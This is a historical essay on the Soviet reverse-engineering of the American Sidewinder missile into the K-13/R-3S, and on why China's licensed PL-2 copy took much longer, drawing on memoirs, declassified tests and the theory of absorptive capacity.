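Accounts of what happened next all describe trouble over an essential component, but they differ on how it ended. In one version, China handed over the missiles and loose parts first, then stalled before handing over the seeker. In Khrushchev's version, the missing pieces never came. When Soviet officials asked about them, the Chinese said they had sent everything, and Soviet researchers spent a long time and a lot of money working out replacements.

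Khrushchev remembered the missing pieces as "little buttons" that he thought had something to do with the magnetic field. He said the researchers had to develop a new alloy and make some chemical batteries smaller to replace them. He dictated this in retirement, and the technical details are doubtful. The AIM-9B used a gas generator and had no battery to make smaller. The magnetic field is a more useful detail, because the seeker contained a spinning magnet and the coils that turned it. The missing buttons and the delayed seeker may well have been the same problem.

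Khrushchev thought the Chinese had either lost the parts or kept them on purpose. The second is certainly possible, since China also wanted to make the missile and a good seeker was the hardest part to replace. If China did hand over a seeker after a delay, it had been holding it back until then. But Khrushchev left out a third explanation, that the parts might not have survived the landing. A missile that hit a MiG or a rice field nose first could easily have lost some small pieces of its seeker, and in that case the Chinese were telling the truth.

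The test flight dates are consistent with the seeker having arrived late, but they don't prove it. Soviet pilots launched the first copies in March 1959 but didn't launch one with working guidance until 21 October. The seven-month gap could be due to Chinese stalling, or equally to the difficulty of making the seeker, even for engineers who had a good sample.

Khrushchev's engineers invited him to their institute outside Moscow and showed him how quickly they could take the American missile apart and put it back together with a single key. This seems to contradict the story of 2,000 damaged pieces. Perhaps the engineers had by then rebuilt one missile from the remains of several, or perhaps one of the finds was nearly whole. A missile can also be complete enough for a demonstration and still lack small parts it needs to work.

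The affair left bad feeling, but it did not cause the split between China and the Soviet Union. In recounting it, Khrushchev also complained that Soviet instructors teaching the Chinese to handle an anti-aircraft missile found one morning that the Chinese had been working on it overnight without them. He thought the Sidewinder episode had further spoiled Soviet feelings towards China, which suggests that they were already bad. According to the Wilson Center, Khrushchev told Zhou in the spring of 1958 that Moscow would pursue arms control with the United States and Britain, months before anyone fired a Sidewinder at a MiG. The dispute over the bomb was far larger. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet government formally cancelled the agreement on military technology, and China never received the prototype bomb.

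The bargain over the Sidewinder continued after that agreement ended. On 30 May 1961 the Soviet government decided to give China the production documents for the K-13, and it sent several sample missiles with them. Moscow had already withdrawn its advisers from China. The Chinese used the documents to produce their own version, the PL-2.

### The Swedish colonel

Ron Westrum, the historian of the Sidewinder project, gives a different explanation in his book. He writes that the Soviets got the plans from Stig Wennerström, a Swedish air force colonel who spied for them. Wennerström was Sweden's air attaché in Washington in the late 1950s and took part in the negotiations that led to Sweden's licence for the Sidewinder. According to Westrum, the Soviets copied the missile so closely that even the part numbers were the same.

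The known Soviet sources all credit the Chinese finds, and none mentions Wennerström. This is the usual reply to the Swedish story, but it is only weak evidence that no drawings arrived. It carries some weight because the designers had no obvious reason to prefer the Chinese story, which was no more flattering to them than the Swedish one would have been. But Soviet intelligence would have kept an agent's name from missile engineers, and an engineer who received a useful drawing might never have learned where it came from.

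The part numbers are weak evidence too. If the American makers had marked a number on a part, anyone who picked the part up in a field could have copied the number. Westrum's argument would be much stronger if the Soviet missile carried numbers that appeared only in American drawings.

The way the Soviet engineers worked suggests that they did not have a full set of plans, at least at the start. Two institutes competed to design a seeker along American lines, and Khrushchev remembered a costly search for the missing parts. Neither would have made much sense if the engineers had detailed drawings of the seeker. The Soviet Union also used its own, weaker rocket propellant, but this is less informative, because it could have had the American recipe and still been unable to make it.

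Espionage could still have helped, and Wennerström did pass on information about the Sidewinder. A government that negotiates a licence and then manufactures the missile needs to know much that taking one apart does not reveal, such as how precisely each part must be made and which tests a finished missile has to pass.

So the two explanations are compatible. Most likely, the Chinese finds started the project and supplied most of the design, while papers from Wennerström perhaps answered some questions along the way. The order to copy the missile came within weeks of the battles over China, in the same month that the Soviet specialists went there. If Moscow had already had complete plans from Washington, it would have had much less reason to send 31 people to look at wreckage, or to put up with Chinese delays over a seeker.

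## How was the missile copied, how fast and how faithfully?

Decree 1313-631 of 28 November 1958 assigned the copying of the Sidewinder to OKB-134, Ivan Toropov's design bureau, and to Plant 134 in the Moscow district of Tushino. According to *R-3S*, an article on a Czech military-history site, M. R. Bisnovat's OKB-4 had been the first choice but was too busy with its own missile. OKB-134 was also developing a missile, the K-7, and Hpasp reports that the government told it to suspend that work.

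Most available accounts of what followed are by enthusiasts, who draw on the same few books. These are mainly a 2005 history of Soviet air-to-air missiles by Markovsky and Perov, but also Shirokorad's missile encyclopedia and Gordon's survey of Soviet aircraft weapons. Websites that agree on a date have often taken it from the same source. Dates with a decree number are probably reliable, because somebody must have seen the decree. The performance figures are less reliable, and at least one of them means different things on different sites.

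The date of the decision to copy the missile is disputed. *R-3, R-13M guided missile* (Placha Hetman, 2020) puts it on 13 October 1958, less than three weeks after the battle over Wenzhou Bay. That may instead be the date of the decision to send the 31 specialists to China, which also needed top-level approval.

### From wreckage to a missile

The engineers started with the 2,000 or so pieces from China and the plastic around the electronics. They brought in master carvers from Yakutia, a region of north-eastern Siberia known for carved bone and mammoth ivory. In Hpasp's account, which cites Markovsky and Perov, the American makers had encased the electronics in the plastic, and the carvers cut out the tiny components without breaking them, a skill nobody in the missile industry had needed before. This makes more sense than the Czech article's account, in which the carvers sorted the pieces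 and the plastic was protection for the journey.

Toropov and B. V. Zhuravlyov led the design work. *Rocket K-25 ("product 370")*, a history of a later Soviet missile, credits a large part in the work to A. L. Lyapin, who later ran the bureau's successor, Vympel. It quotes E. A. Fedosov's opinion that Lyapin was more a technologist than a designer. In Soviet industry, a technologist worked out how a factory would make something, which was much of the job on the K-13.

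The seeker was the hardest part to copy. Two institutes, NII-10 and NII-569, developed competing versions based on the American seeker, which had an uncooled lead sulphide detector, but neither could reproduce it piece by piece. The missile used the TGS-13, developed by D. M. Khorol's team at NII-569, instead of NII-10's IGS-59. Soviet industry also couldn't make the American rocket propellant, so OKB-134 used a Soviet one.

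In March 1959, less than four months after the order, a modified MiG-19 made two test releases of the missile. Twelve "ballistic" (unguided) firings followed. Such firings can test whether the missile leaves its rail cleanly, burns its motor properly and flies stably, but they don't test the seeker. The March date therefore shows only how quickly the bureau could make the tube, motor and fins.

These parts had problems too. In one series of three launches, the self-destruct mechanism failed, and five shots at ground targets were unsatisfactory. The engineers spent the summer improving the missile.

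Meanwhile, the officials who thought the Sidewinder had done badly over China tried to stop the project. Dmitry Ustinov, a deputy chairman of the Soviet Council of Ministers, replied by blaming the Taiwanese pilots' inexperience rather than the weapon. According to Hpasp, the Soviet Air Force knew of only five launches.

Ustinov won the argument, which five launches could not have settled. A missile that hits half the time has a nearly one in five chance of scoring at most one hit in five shots. But these few launches may explain the low opinion. If searchers found parts of three missiles, and a fourth came home stuck in a MiG, then at most one of the five had worked properly. That contradicts Taiwan's claim of four kills from six missiles, but Soviet officials were counting wreckage and had no reason to trust Taiwan's figures.

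The first launch with working guidance, on 21 October 1959, was against a heat source descending on a parachute, a very easy target because it hardly moves across the missile's view. An SM-12, a development of the MiG-19, carried the missile because the MiG-21 prototype the planners wanted was not ready. Next, SM-12s fired two missiles with instruments and one with a live warhead at a remotely controlled MiG-15, and on 8 December a K-13 shot down a pilotless MiG-15 for the first time. These shots were at altitudes of 11.8 to 13 kilometres and ranges of 1.7 to 2.6 kilometres. The tests showed that the copy worked in thin, cold air, the conditions that suited it best.

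State trials, the official tests before a Soviet weapon could enter service, began on 12 December. The missiles brought down five MiG-15s, including two hit by missiles fired from a MiG-21 prototype. On 2 February 1960, 52 days after the trials began, the government ordered production at Plant 43 in Moscow and Plant 485 in Kiev.

### From the K-13 to the R-3S

The order of February 1960 led at first to only a small run of a missile that its makers were already changing, although some accounts date mass production from that month. According to Valka.cz's *R-3 / R-13*, the first version appeared only in small numbers from 1960, and the version made in quantity, the R-3S, probably entered production in 1962. Placha Hetman also treats the first K-13 as a transitional type.

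On 22 August 1959, two months before the shot at the parachute target and before the missile had ever guided itself, the Soviet government ordered a better version by decree. According to Missilery.info, it was to work at launch ranges from 0.4 to 7.6 kilometres and at heights up to 21.5 kilometres. To reach the longer range, the missile needed onboard power for longer, so its gas generator had to be modified. The modified missile was the K-13A, which the air force called the R-3S.

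Joint tests began in early 1960. In some, the testers had the seekers track crewed aircraft, including MiG-19s, MiG-21s and the much larger Tu-16 bomber, without firing any missiles. In the live tests, they fired at pilotless MiG-17s and Il-28 bombers. In August they recommended the K-13A for service with the MiG-21, but the work ran late. When the government accepted the first missile-carrying MiG-21 that October, it left the characteristics of the aircraft's main weapon undefined. By June 1961 the testers had launched 32 of the improved missiles and shot down five MiG-17s and one Il-28. Test missiles often carry instruments in place of a warhead, so these figures don't give a hit rate. The government accepted the R-3S on 2 March 1962.

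Most descriptions of this change give two figures, 11 seconds for the first K-13 and 21 or 22 seconds for the R-3S, but they disagree about what the figures measure. Some treat them as the time the seeker took to settle or start up, and so present the R-3S as a step backwards, accepted to make manufacture easier. *R-3, R-13M guided missile* applies them to the rocket motor. *R-3S* gives them as the longest time the missile's stabilization system could work.

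The 22 seconds cannot be the motor's burn time, which Placha Hetman's own description gives as 1.7 to 3.3 seconds. It is also very unlikely to be the seeker's start-up time. According to Missilery.info, the aircraft powered the missile from before take-off and kept the seeker working, so the seeker would have had far more than 22 seconds to settle before the pilot met an enemy. The figure cannot be a delay after launch either, because the missile began to steer about half a second after it left the rail and would have hit or missed its target by 22 seconds.

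The numbers make good sense as the time for which the missile could steer. Missilery.info gives the R-3S at least 21 seconds of controlled flight, Hpasp gives its power supply 21 seconds, and Info Eduard's *The R-3S Guided Air-Air Missile* lists a "guided flight endurance" of 21 seconds. It also fits the ranges. Placha Hetman has the maximum range growing from 3,500 metres to 7,000 between the two versions. If steering time set the limit, the missile gained on its target at an average of

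3,500 / 11 ≈ 320 metres per second in the K-13, and 7,000 / 21 ≈ 330 metres per second in the R-3S.

The two speeds are nearly the same, as expected for missiles with similar motors. The ranges match slightly more closely than expected, given that they may not refer to exactly the same height. Still, no other reading explains why the range doubled when the number did. The "settling time" was probably a mistranslation of a Russian phrase for operating time, and the 22 was probably a rounded 21.

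The American AIM-9B could steer for about 20 seconds. If the 11-second figure is right, the first K-13 could steer for little more than half as long, and the "improved" R-3S mostly caught up with the missile that the engineers had taken apart three years earlier. The gas generator burned a solid charge, like the motor, so the propellant problems may have affected it too, though this is a guess.

### How fast was it?

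The answer depends heavily on which event counts as the end.

| End point | Date | Months after the battle | Months after the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unguided firings | March 1959 | 5 to 6 | 3 to 4 |
| First guided shot | 21 October 1959 | 13 | 11 |
| Production order | 2 February 1960 | 16 | 14 |
| R-3S completes state tests | End of June 1961 | 33 | 31 |
| R-3S accepted for service | 2 March 1962 | 41 | 39 |

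41 months is the better figure for how long the Soviet Union took to produce, in large numbers, a copy that matched the AIM-9B. Writers who want to show how quickly it copied the missile usually stop at 1960. That is fair for when the copy first worked and the government committed itself to making it, but the government had only ordered production, and the version it ordered could not do everything the AIM-9B could.

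Either way, copying the missile was faster than inventing it. *The Almost-Unbelievable True Story of the Sidewinder Missile*, from Popular Mechanics, dates McLean's idea to 1946. He began work the next year, and the Navy approved production in March 1955, about eight years later. The Soviet engineers went from the order to the same kind of approval in 14 months, about a seventh of the time. China Lake took seven years from the first funding to the end of development, while the R-3S took 39 months from the order to acceptance, a bit less than half as long. The Soviet advantage is smaller when the end point is closer to a weapon that squadrons could rely on.

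The copiers saved the most time in test firing, because they already knew that a spinning mirror could steer a missile. China Lake fired its first test missiles in 1951 and had its first success against a drone in September 1953. OKB-134 took about nine months to go from its first launches to destroying a MiG-15.

Copying looks less impressive when the R-3S is compared with the Soviet Union's own K-5 missile. The K-5's designers received their specific task in 1952, and the military adopted the missile about four years later, in 1956. The R-3S took three and a quarter years, even with a finished American design to work from. The K-5 group did have a head start, because it had been working on beam riding since 1948. Even so, a Soviet missile programme in the 1950s might take four years from a firm requirement to service, and copying seems to have saved less of that time than the story of the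 dud in the MiG suggests. Some of the time is spent on trials, tooling and paperwork, which a captured missile does little to shorten.

### How faithful was it?

The K-13 looked very similar to the Sidewinder from the outside. Its diameter was 127 millimetres, exactly five inches, which was an odd size for a country that used the metric system. The table compares the AIM-9B Sidewinder with the R-3S, the K-13 version with the best-documented figures.

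| Feature | AIM-9B | R-3S |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 127 mm | 127 mm |
| Length | 2,830 mm | 2,838 mm |
| Launch weight | about 70 kg | 75.3 kg |
| Warhead | 4.5 kg | 11.3 kg |
| Thrust multiplied by burn time | about 38,500 newton-seconds | 38,000 to 40,000 newton-seconds |
| Steering time | about 20 s | 21 s |
| Maximum range at low altitude | 1.8 km | 2 km |
| Most the pilot could pull at launch | 2 g | 2 g |

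The Soviet missile also copied the Sidewinder's mechanisms. It had small movable fins at the front and large fixed fins at the back, with a rolleron on each rear fin. It had no autopilot, and Missilery.info explains that its fins worked against the torque of the airflow, as McLean's did. So the Soviet engineers had understood the least obvious idea in the American missile, or had at least reproduced it correctly.

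The designers deliberately changed the warhead. Soviet tests showed that 4.5 kilograms was too little, so they replaced it with an 11.3-kilogram warhead that burst into hundreds of fragments with an effective radius of about 10 metres. The warhead gained 6.8 kilograms, more than the missile as a whole did, so something else must have become slightly lighter.

### Was the propellant really worse?

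The published figures for the R-3S don't support the claim, made in *R-3S* and other accounts, that the Soviet propellant was an inferior substitute for the American one. Hpasp gives the American motor a thrust of 17,500 newtons for 2.2 seconds, a total impulse of 38,500 newton-seconds, which is within the range given for the Soviet motor. The weight of propellant was also nearly the same, about 20 kilograms against 20.5.

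Ignoring air resistance, a rocket gains a speed of

u × ln(m₀ / m₁),

where u is the newton-seconds it gets from each kilogram of propellant, and m₀ and m₁ are its mass before and after the burn. For the AIM-9B, u is about 1,925, and the gain is 1,925 × ln(70 / 50), or roughly 650 metres per second. For the R-3S, taking 39,000 newton-seconds, u is about 1,900 and the gain is 1,900 × ln(75.3 / 54.8), or roughly 600. The Soviet missile was some 7 percent slower, and nearly all of the difference comes from its heavier body.

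The complaint about the propellant may be true of the first K-13, since Placha Hetman credits the R-3S with a better motor. It may also be about inconsistent burning rather than energy. The Soviet motor's burn time varied from 1.7 to 3.2 seconds, so its average thrust ranged from about 12,000 to 23,000 newtons. Hpasp connects the variation with altitude. The direct cause is probably the temperature of the charge, because propellants of this kind burn more slowly when cold and the air is colder at high altitude. The American figure of 2.2 seconds is a single nominal value, so it doesn't show whether the original motor was more consistent.

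### The seeker under test

American tests provide the best evidence about the seeker, because they don't depend on Soviet recollections. *Have Cargo Captive Flight Tests* (1974), a formerly secret report by the Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, describes trials between 1969 and 1971 with real Atoll guidance units, the front section of the missile. In February 1971, testers in Florida mounted one eleven inches from an AIM-9B unit picked at random from stock, on the same platform, and pointed both at a C-130 transport as it flew past at low level.

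The two missiles responded to the same band of infrared and had the same nominal field of view, and both lost an aircraft that passed half a mile or more to the side. In separate flights against a fighter carrying an infrared decoy, the decoy had to be more than twice as bright as the aircraft to reliably draw either missile away.

The two seekers also differed consistently. In all 24 of the tabulated runs in which the C-130 was flying away, the AIM-9B tracked it farther than the Soviet unit did, by a median of about 50%. In one typical run, the Soviet unit lost the aircraft at 2.1 kilometres and the American one at 3.4. The Soviet seeker had a higher tracking rate, meaning it turned faster towards whatever it detected. This should have helped against a target crossing its path, but it also meant that decoys pulled it away sooner.

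The comparison covers only one example of each missile, so some of the gap could be due to chance. The Soviet unit, number 13, may have been old or badly stored, and detectors varied even within one factory. But wear is a less likely explanation for the higher tracking rate. That looks like a different choice in the electronics, as one would expect if Khorol's team had designed its own seeker on the American plan. The shorter tracking distance would fit a less sensitive detector, which was the part a sample revealed least about how to make.

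US Navy analysts were less interested in such differences. Toothman and Loughmiller (1971), in *F-4B and F-8 Flare Effectiveness Against the ATOLL Missile (AA-2)*, called the Soviet missile "an accurate copy of the early Sidewinder" and simulated it on a computer to see whether flares would protect Navy fighters. Their judgement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they partly assumed that the missile was an accurate copy. For example, they calculated the size of a target's image inside the Soviet seeker using a formula derived for the AIM-9B.

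Their description does show how copying a strength can also copy a weakness. The spinning disc in front of the detector had a chequered pattern in 15 rings. A cloud's image covers several rings at once, and the signals from neighbouring rings cancel, so the missile mostly ignores the cloud. But the signals from two equally bright points in neighbouring rings also cancel, and while they do, the missile has nothing to follow. A copier who kept the pattern because it worked against clouds also copied this flaw, perhaps unknowingly.

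### Did the order demand an exact copy?

Accounts differ on how closely OKB-134 had to copy the American missile. In one, the decree simply ordered the bureau to copy it and put it into production. In another, the bureau never had to reproduce every detail, unlike the engineers who copied the American B-29 bomber in the 1940s. The wording of the decree would settle this, but the accounts only paraphrase it.

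The engineers' work supports the second view. They more than doubled the weight of the warhead, and two institutes competed over the seeker, which makes sense only if one seeker could be better than another. The decree of August 1959 set ranges and heights but let the designers decide how to achieve them. Most likely the government wanted a Soviet Sidewinder soon, and the bureau stayed close to the original wherever it could because that was the quickest way to get one. Where Soviet industry couldn't reproduce the original, the engineers substituted something of their own.

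### Swapped parts and copied numbers

Two claims make the copy sound more literal than this. The first, which goes back to the Navy's armament museum at China Lake, is that parts of an AIM-9 and an Atoll were interchangeable and either combination would still work. The museum's staff were in a good position to know. The Czech article makes the second, narrower claim that the R-3S fitted the launchers on American aircraft.

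Both are believable for whole sections of the missile. The AIM-9B's self-contained front section needed few connections to the rest, so if the Soviet designers copied the joint and the wiring across it, an American nose could well have worked on a Soviet body. That doesn't mean a mechanic could have swapped a gyroscope or an amplifier. Missilery.info notes that the R-3S's makers adjusted the seeker and the steering compartment together after joining them, so even two Soviet halves from different missiles might not have worked well without fresh adjustment. The Soviet seeker also tracked at a different rate from the American one, so its insides were not the same.

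The second claim, from Ron Westrum, is that even the part numbers matched. But the main assemblies of the R-3S had Soviet designations: 451-K for the seeker, 454-K for the proximity fuze and PRD-80A for the motor. Any American numbers that were copied were on smaller parts, and not on all of those, because Soviet engineers designed some parts themselves and had no American number to copy.

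## Why did the Soviet Union manage it sooner than China?

China had the fallen Sidewinders first, and in 1961 it also received Soviet production documents for the finished copy and several sample missiles. But its own version, the PL-2, did not pass testing until 1967, more than five years after the Soviet air force had accepted the R-3S. Other countries built the same missile under licence. Since all of them worked from one basic design, the differences in their results must come mostly from the copiers and their circumstances.

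### From documents to a working missile

The fullest chronology of the PL-2 is in *Chinese Air-To-Air missiles, History, Performance & Discussion*, a thread on a video-game forum. A forum thread is a weak source, but this one lists several Chinese books and articles, and its dates fit other accounts, in which Chinese engineers started copying the K-13 in 1962 and fired their copy in 1967. According to the thread, they finished a first batch of 18 missiles in November 1966, fired 19 in March 1967 and 22 in May, and obtained state certification that November. Series production began only in August 1970.

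| Country | What its engineers had | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Damaged parts of several Sidewinders | Order of November 1958 | R-3S accepted in March 1962, after 39 months |
| China | Soviet documents and sample K-13s | Soviet decision of May 1961 to supply them | PL-2 certified in November 1967, after 78 months |
| Czechoslovakia | Soviet licence, documents and advice | Agreement of August 1960 | First test missiles all missed; deliveries planned from 1965 |

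The Soviet acceptance of the R-3S and the Chinese certification of the PL-2 are roughly equivalent milestones, when each government declared that its missile worked well enough to use. By that measure, China took twice as long with documents and complete samples as the Soviet design bureau, OKB-134, took with about 2,000 damaged pieces. Counting from 1962, when the Chinese engineers started work, China took between 59 and 70 months, still at least 50% longer than OKB-134.

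China had also tried to copy the Sidewinder by itself in 1958 and failed, but the attempt must have been too short for a fair comparison with the Soviet one. The parts were in Moscow by around the end of the year, so unless the Chinese kept one of the missiles back, their engineers had about three months with them. OKB-134 took eleven months from its order just to fire a missile with working guidance. The years after 1961 are a much better test of what Chinese industry could do.

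### China's first air-to-air missile

When the K-13 documents arrived, Factory 331 in the southern city of Zhuzhou, which was to use them, was still struggling with another Soviet missile, the K-5. Soviet fighters already carried this radar-guided weapon in 1958, and China called its version the PL-1.

*揭秘中国首枚空空导弹研制* (Wu 吴, 2013), a colleague's short memoir of the missile's chief designer, dates the order to develop the missile to September 1958, the same month as the battle. The chief designer, Zhu Chuanqian, was about 31. He had a degree in chemical engineering and a year of Russian, and had worked as a secretary, a translator and a chief inspector. The job required electronics, optics and control theory. The Soviet Union supplied the documents, and Zhu translated them himself, often staying at work for days at a time.

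Target tests began in the summer of 1960, just as Moscow recalled its experts from China. According to Wu, Zhu had expected this. He had copied as much of the experts' data as he could and memorized the formulas and figures he had no time to copy, which he later wrote down without a mistake. The memoir is a tribute and probably exaggerates his feat of memory. But the story would make little sense if the official documents had been sufficient. The experts evidently had calculations and data that the Chinese needed and the documents lacked.

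The first missile missed its target. The fault turned out to be in the radar's calibration, but nobody knew that at the time, so Zhu's team checked every document and every step of manufacture again and again. A beam-riding missile follows the radar beam, so if the radar is half a degree out, the centre of the beam is 26 metres off at a range of three kilometres, and a working missile will fly past the target. An experienced team might have suspected the radar early, but Zhu's team was building its first missile and had no way of knowing which of several hundred things was most likely to be wrong.

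A missile eventually hit its target, and the PL-1 entered service in 1964, about six years after the order. The Soviet original took about four years. Its designers had a head start in beam riding but no finished missile to copy.

The PL-1 was then almost useless because, like the K-5, it needed a fighter with a matching radar. The Chinese fighter for it was the J-6A, a licence-built version of the Soviet MiG-19. It first flew in 1958, but Aita (2025), in *Modernization of the Chinese Air Force in the Late Maoist Period (1959-1976)*, reports that it missed its required performance and was so badly made that the air force refused to accept it. According to the forum thread, the factory delivered only 66 and had to take back and rework all of the early ones. The air force scrapped the aircraft in 1967 and kept the missiles in a warehouse until retiring them in 1975.

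The K-13 should have suited China much better, since it could go on ordinary fighters and China had plenty of them, including the J-5s that had faced the Sidewinder in 1958. A lack of suitable aircraft therefore can't explain the PL-2's slow progress. The PL-1 may explain some of it, because it was the factory's first missile and took until 1964 to finish, which left few experienced people to work on a second.

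### What each country already had

*Protocol No. 1 of the Joint Meeting of the Delegations* (1957), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, records how Chinese officials described their missile industry to their Soviet counterparts a year before the Sidewinders fell. Qian Xuesen, the American-trained engineer who led the Chinese delegation, said the country's missile research institute had more than 500 staff. About 400 had left university that year or the year before, and the rest had three or four years of experience. The institute had ordered a wind tunnel from East Germany and expected it the following year. A test range was still being planned, and the delegation hoped to complete it in 1961.

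Two of the gaps that the Chinese officials described would have directly affected a Sidewinder copy. China had no factory for missile gyroscopes, and its valve factories had trouble making miniature valves that could withstand heat and vibration. Even a Chinese engineer who understood the seeker perfectly in 1958 would have had nowhere to order the parts.

The Chinese colleges Qian listed were producing more than 5,500 graduates a year in aviation, electronics and weapons, so China must have had many more engineers by the time work on the PL-2 began than it had in 1957. Most of them would still have been in their twenties and working on their first missile.

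The Soviet Union had made its beginner's mistakes earlier, on the K-5. By the end of 1958, its factories had built thousands of air-to-air missiles, and it had several missile design bureaus, firing ranges, and aircraft to use as launchers and targets in tests.

Soviet engineers had also been working on heat seekers for about three years. In 1955, according to redstar.gr, the design bureau OKB-4 began the K-8, a missile with a choice of radar or infrared guidance. The K-8 kept OKB-4 too busy to copy the Sidewinder. Its infrared seeker came from a design office later named Geofizika, and some accounts also use that name for NII-569, the institute where Khorol's team made the K-13's seeker. If they are right, many of the people who had to reproduce the American seeker had spent years trying to build their own. Even if the two offices were separate, Soviet industry must already have been making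 infrared detectors of some kind, which helped greatly with the part that was hardest to copy from a sample.

The K-8 also suggests what the Soviet Union would have had without the Sidewinder. It entered service in February 1962, a month before the R-3S, after about seven years of work. A later infrared version weighed 272 kilograms, more than three and a half times as much as the R-3S, and went on large interceptors. So the Soviet Union could build a heat-seeking missile by itself, but copying the Sidewinder gave it a small, simple one for ordinary fighters in less than half the time.

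### Building the missile under licence

Czechoslovakia had difficulties even with an old and capable arms industry, no famine, and good relations with Moscow. Its government agreed in August 1960 to build the R-3S under licence. In July 1961, six Soviet specialists came to judge whether its factories and test sites could do the work. Konstrukta, a company in Trenčín, adapted the Soviet documents to local conditions, and an engineering works at Adamov was to deliver the finished missiles.

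The first tests took place over the steppe of Kazakhstan, and every missile missed. The engineers corrected the faults, and later tests went smoothly. Whatever the faults were, neither a complete set of documents nor a visit from Soviet specialists had prevented them. But the Czechoslovak engineers could keep working with the missile's designers, whereas in China those designers had just left or were preparing to leave when a missile missed in 1960.

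The Czechoslovak plans also suggest how much labour the simple-looking missile required. In 1961, planners expected 4,100 to 4,300 workers to make 4,000 missiles a year, or slightly more than one worker-year per missile. The Czechoslovak air force wanted 3,440 between 1965 and 1970, at 171,000 crowns each. That is fewer than 600 a year, about a seventh of the planned output, so the planners presumably expected to export most of the missiles. Actual output may have been far lower, but a state that wanted the K-13 in quantity needed thousands of workers.

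The West German manufacturer Bodenseewerk Gerätetechnik built about 9,200 Sidewinders, in a version for NATO air forces, under American licence. This shows that a strong engineering industry could mass-produce the missile with drawings and a licensor's help, but not how long the factory took to learn. The Soviet Union had a comparable industry and also succeeded, without the drawings or the help.

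Missilery.info lists China, India and Romania as countries that set up licensed production of the K-13. Their industries differed greatly, so the missile can't have been very hard to make for anyone with documents, money and enough time. McLean had insisted on a simple design, which made it possible for many countries to build the missile, but how quickly they did so depended much more on their own capabilities.

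### Absorptive capacity

The Soviet engineers had more of what management scholars call absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, set out to explain why some firms profit more than others from outside knowledge. They define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognize the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. They argue that it depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. Firms build it partly by training people, but also as a by-product of doing their own research and running their own factories.

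Some of their evidence comes from a 1984 psychology experiment. Students who already knew one programming language, Pascal, learned another, LISP, much more effectively than students who started with LISP, partly because they already understood various programming concepts. An engineer who had spent three years on the K-8's seeker would have had a similar advantage with the Sidewinder's. The spinning disc, the detector and the gyroscope would all have been familiar, so the engineer could have concentrated on what McLean had done differently.

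Of the three parts of the definition, China probably had the most difficulty with applying the design, which meant manufacturing the missile. It recognized the missile's value, as its bargaining with Moscow showed. It is harder to say how well Chinese engineers understood the design, since from 1961 they could rely on Soviet documents for much of that understanding. They needed more than four years, and possibly almost five, from the start of work to produce the first 18 missiles, but then only a year to fire 41 and get the design certified. If they had misunderstood how the missile worked, the firings would probably have taken much longer.

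Cohen and Levinthal also describe "gatekeepers", people who follow outside developments and translate them into terms their colleagues can use. Zhu Chuanqian did this with a Russian dictionary. But Cohen and Levinthal argue that a few gatekeepers may not be enough, because their colleagues must have the background to use what they pass on. Zhu could translate a Russian instruction for calibrating a radar, but that did not give his colleagues experience in calibrating one.

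Under the theory, an organization's capacity also includes knowing who knows what. Moscow sent 31 specialists from 17 organizations to examine the wreckage, so someone in the government must have known which organizations to ask. In 1957, China had a long list of institutes but was still setting some of them up.

Most of the evidence about prior knowledge in this case predates the result, which matters because inferring a country's absorptive capacity from its success or failure would explain nothing. Work on the Soviet K-8 began in 1955, and the Chinese officials described their lack of a gyroscope factory in September 1957. Someone who knew both facts in the summer of 1958 could reasonably have predicted that the Soviet Union would copy an American heat-seeking missile faster than China would. The theory does not predict how much faster, though, and Cohen and Levinthal wrote about firms,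 which rarely face disruptions like China's famine.

### Famine, politics and priorities

China's Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialize rapidly, began in 1958. It moved huge numbers of people from farming into steelmaking, and the food shortages that followed turned into a famine. In August 1959 Mao dismissed the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, who had criticized the campaign. Peng had been the main advocate of a modern, professional army, and Aita writes that the push for modernization weakened after his fall. In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a decade of purges during which many factories closed.

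The famine and the Cultural Revolution explain some parts of the PL-2's delay better than others. The famine is a good explanation for why the documents supplied in 1961 led to little before 1962. The Cultural Revolution is the usual explanation for the gap of nearly three years between certification in November 1967 and series production in August 1970. Production also moved from Zhuzhou to another factory, in Hanzhong, during that gap. But the longest part of the delay, from 1962 to the completion of the first batch in November 1966, falls mostly between the two disasters.

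That period was turbulent too. Zhu came from a family of Shanghai capitalists, and Wu recalls that political investigators targeted him from the campaigns of the early 1960s until the end of the Cultural Revolution. Officials removed him from his posts twice and labelled him a "reactionary academic authority", although he was one of the few people in the country who had already taken an air-to-air missile from documents to a hit. Absorptive capacity and political turmoil therefore partly overlap as explanations, because China had few experienced people and kept some of them from doing their jobs.

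The Soviet experts left the PL-1 project at a bad time, in the middle of target tests. The PL-2 never had resident Soviet experts, because Moscow had recalled them the year before it sent the documents. Chinese engineers therefore lacked the kind of help available in Czechoslovakia, where the first missiles also failed.

Priority probably mattered a great deal too. In October 1964, despite the same famine and without the same Soviet experts, China successfully tested an atomic bomb, a far harder project than a small missile. Aita, citing the memoirs of Nie Rongzhen, who directed China's defence research, writes that Mao strongly backed atomic bombs and missiles after the Soviet Union stopped helping. But Chinese leaders cared most about large missiles. In the 1957 talks, Qian listed his government's three requirements: a missile that could reach Japan or the Philippines, a defence against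 invasion by sea, and a defence of Chinese cities against bombers. An air-to-air missile would have helped only with the third, and only in part. The Soviet government, by contrast, ordered its copy within weeks of the battle and kept the project going despite opposition.

A later Chinese project gives a rough idea of how long such work took in quieter times. In September 1983, China began a programme to produce the Israeli Python-3 missile under licence as the PL-8. According to the forum thread, the first completely Chinese-built version received certification in the spring of 1989, about five and a half years later. The PL-2 had taken five or six years from the start of work to certification. The comparison is loose, because the Python-3 was a more complicated missile and China was in less of a hurry. But it suggests that Chinese industry needed about that long to learn to build a foreign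 missile, and that turmoil was not the main reason for the pace of the 1960s.

China's attempt to improve on the K-13 went much worse. In June 1962, before it had built a single PL-2, China began work on the PL-3, a faster and longer-ranged missile of its own design. The designers finished 20 missiles in 1968 and 30 more in 1969, completed the tests in 1974 and received certification in 1980. The PL-3 was barely better than the PL-2 and had an unreliable proximity fuze, and the government cancelled it in 1983. The engineers had started changing a design before they had any experience of making it, which Cohen and Levinthal would expect to go badly. But the Cultural Revolution also disrupted the project, so it isn't clear which cause mattered more.

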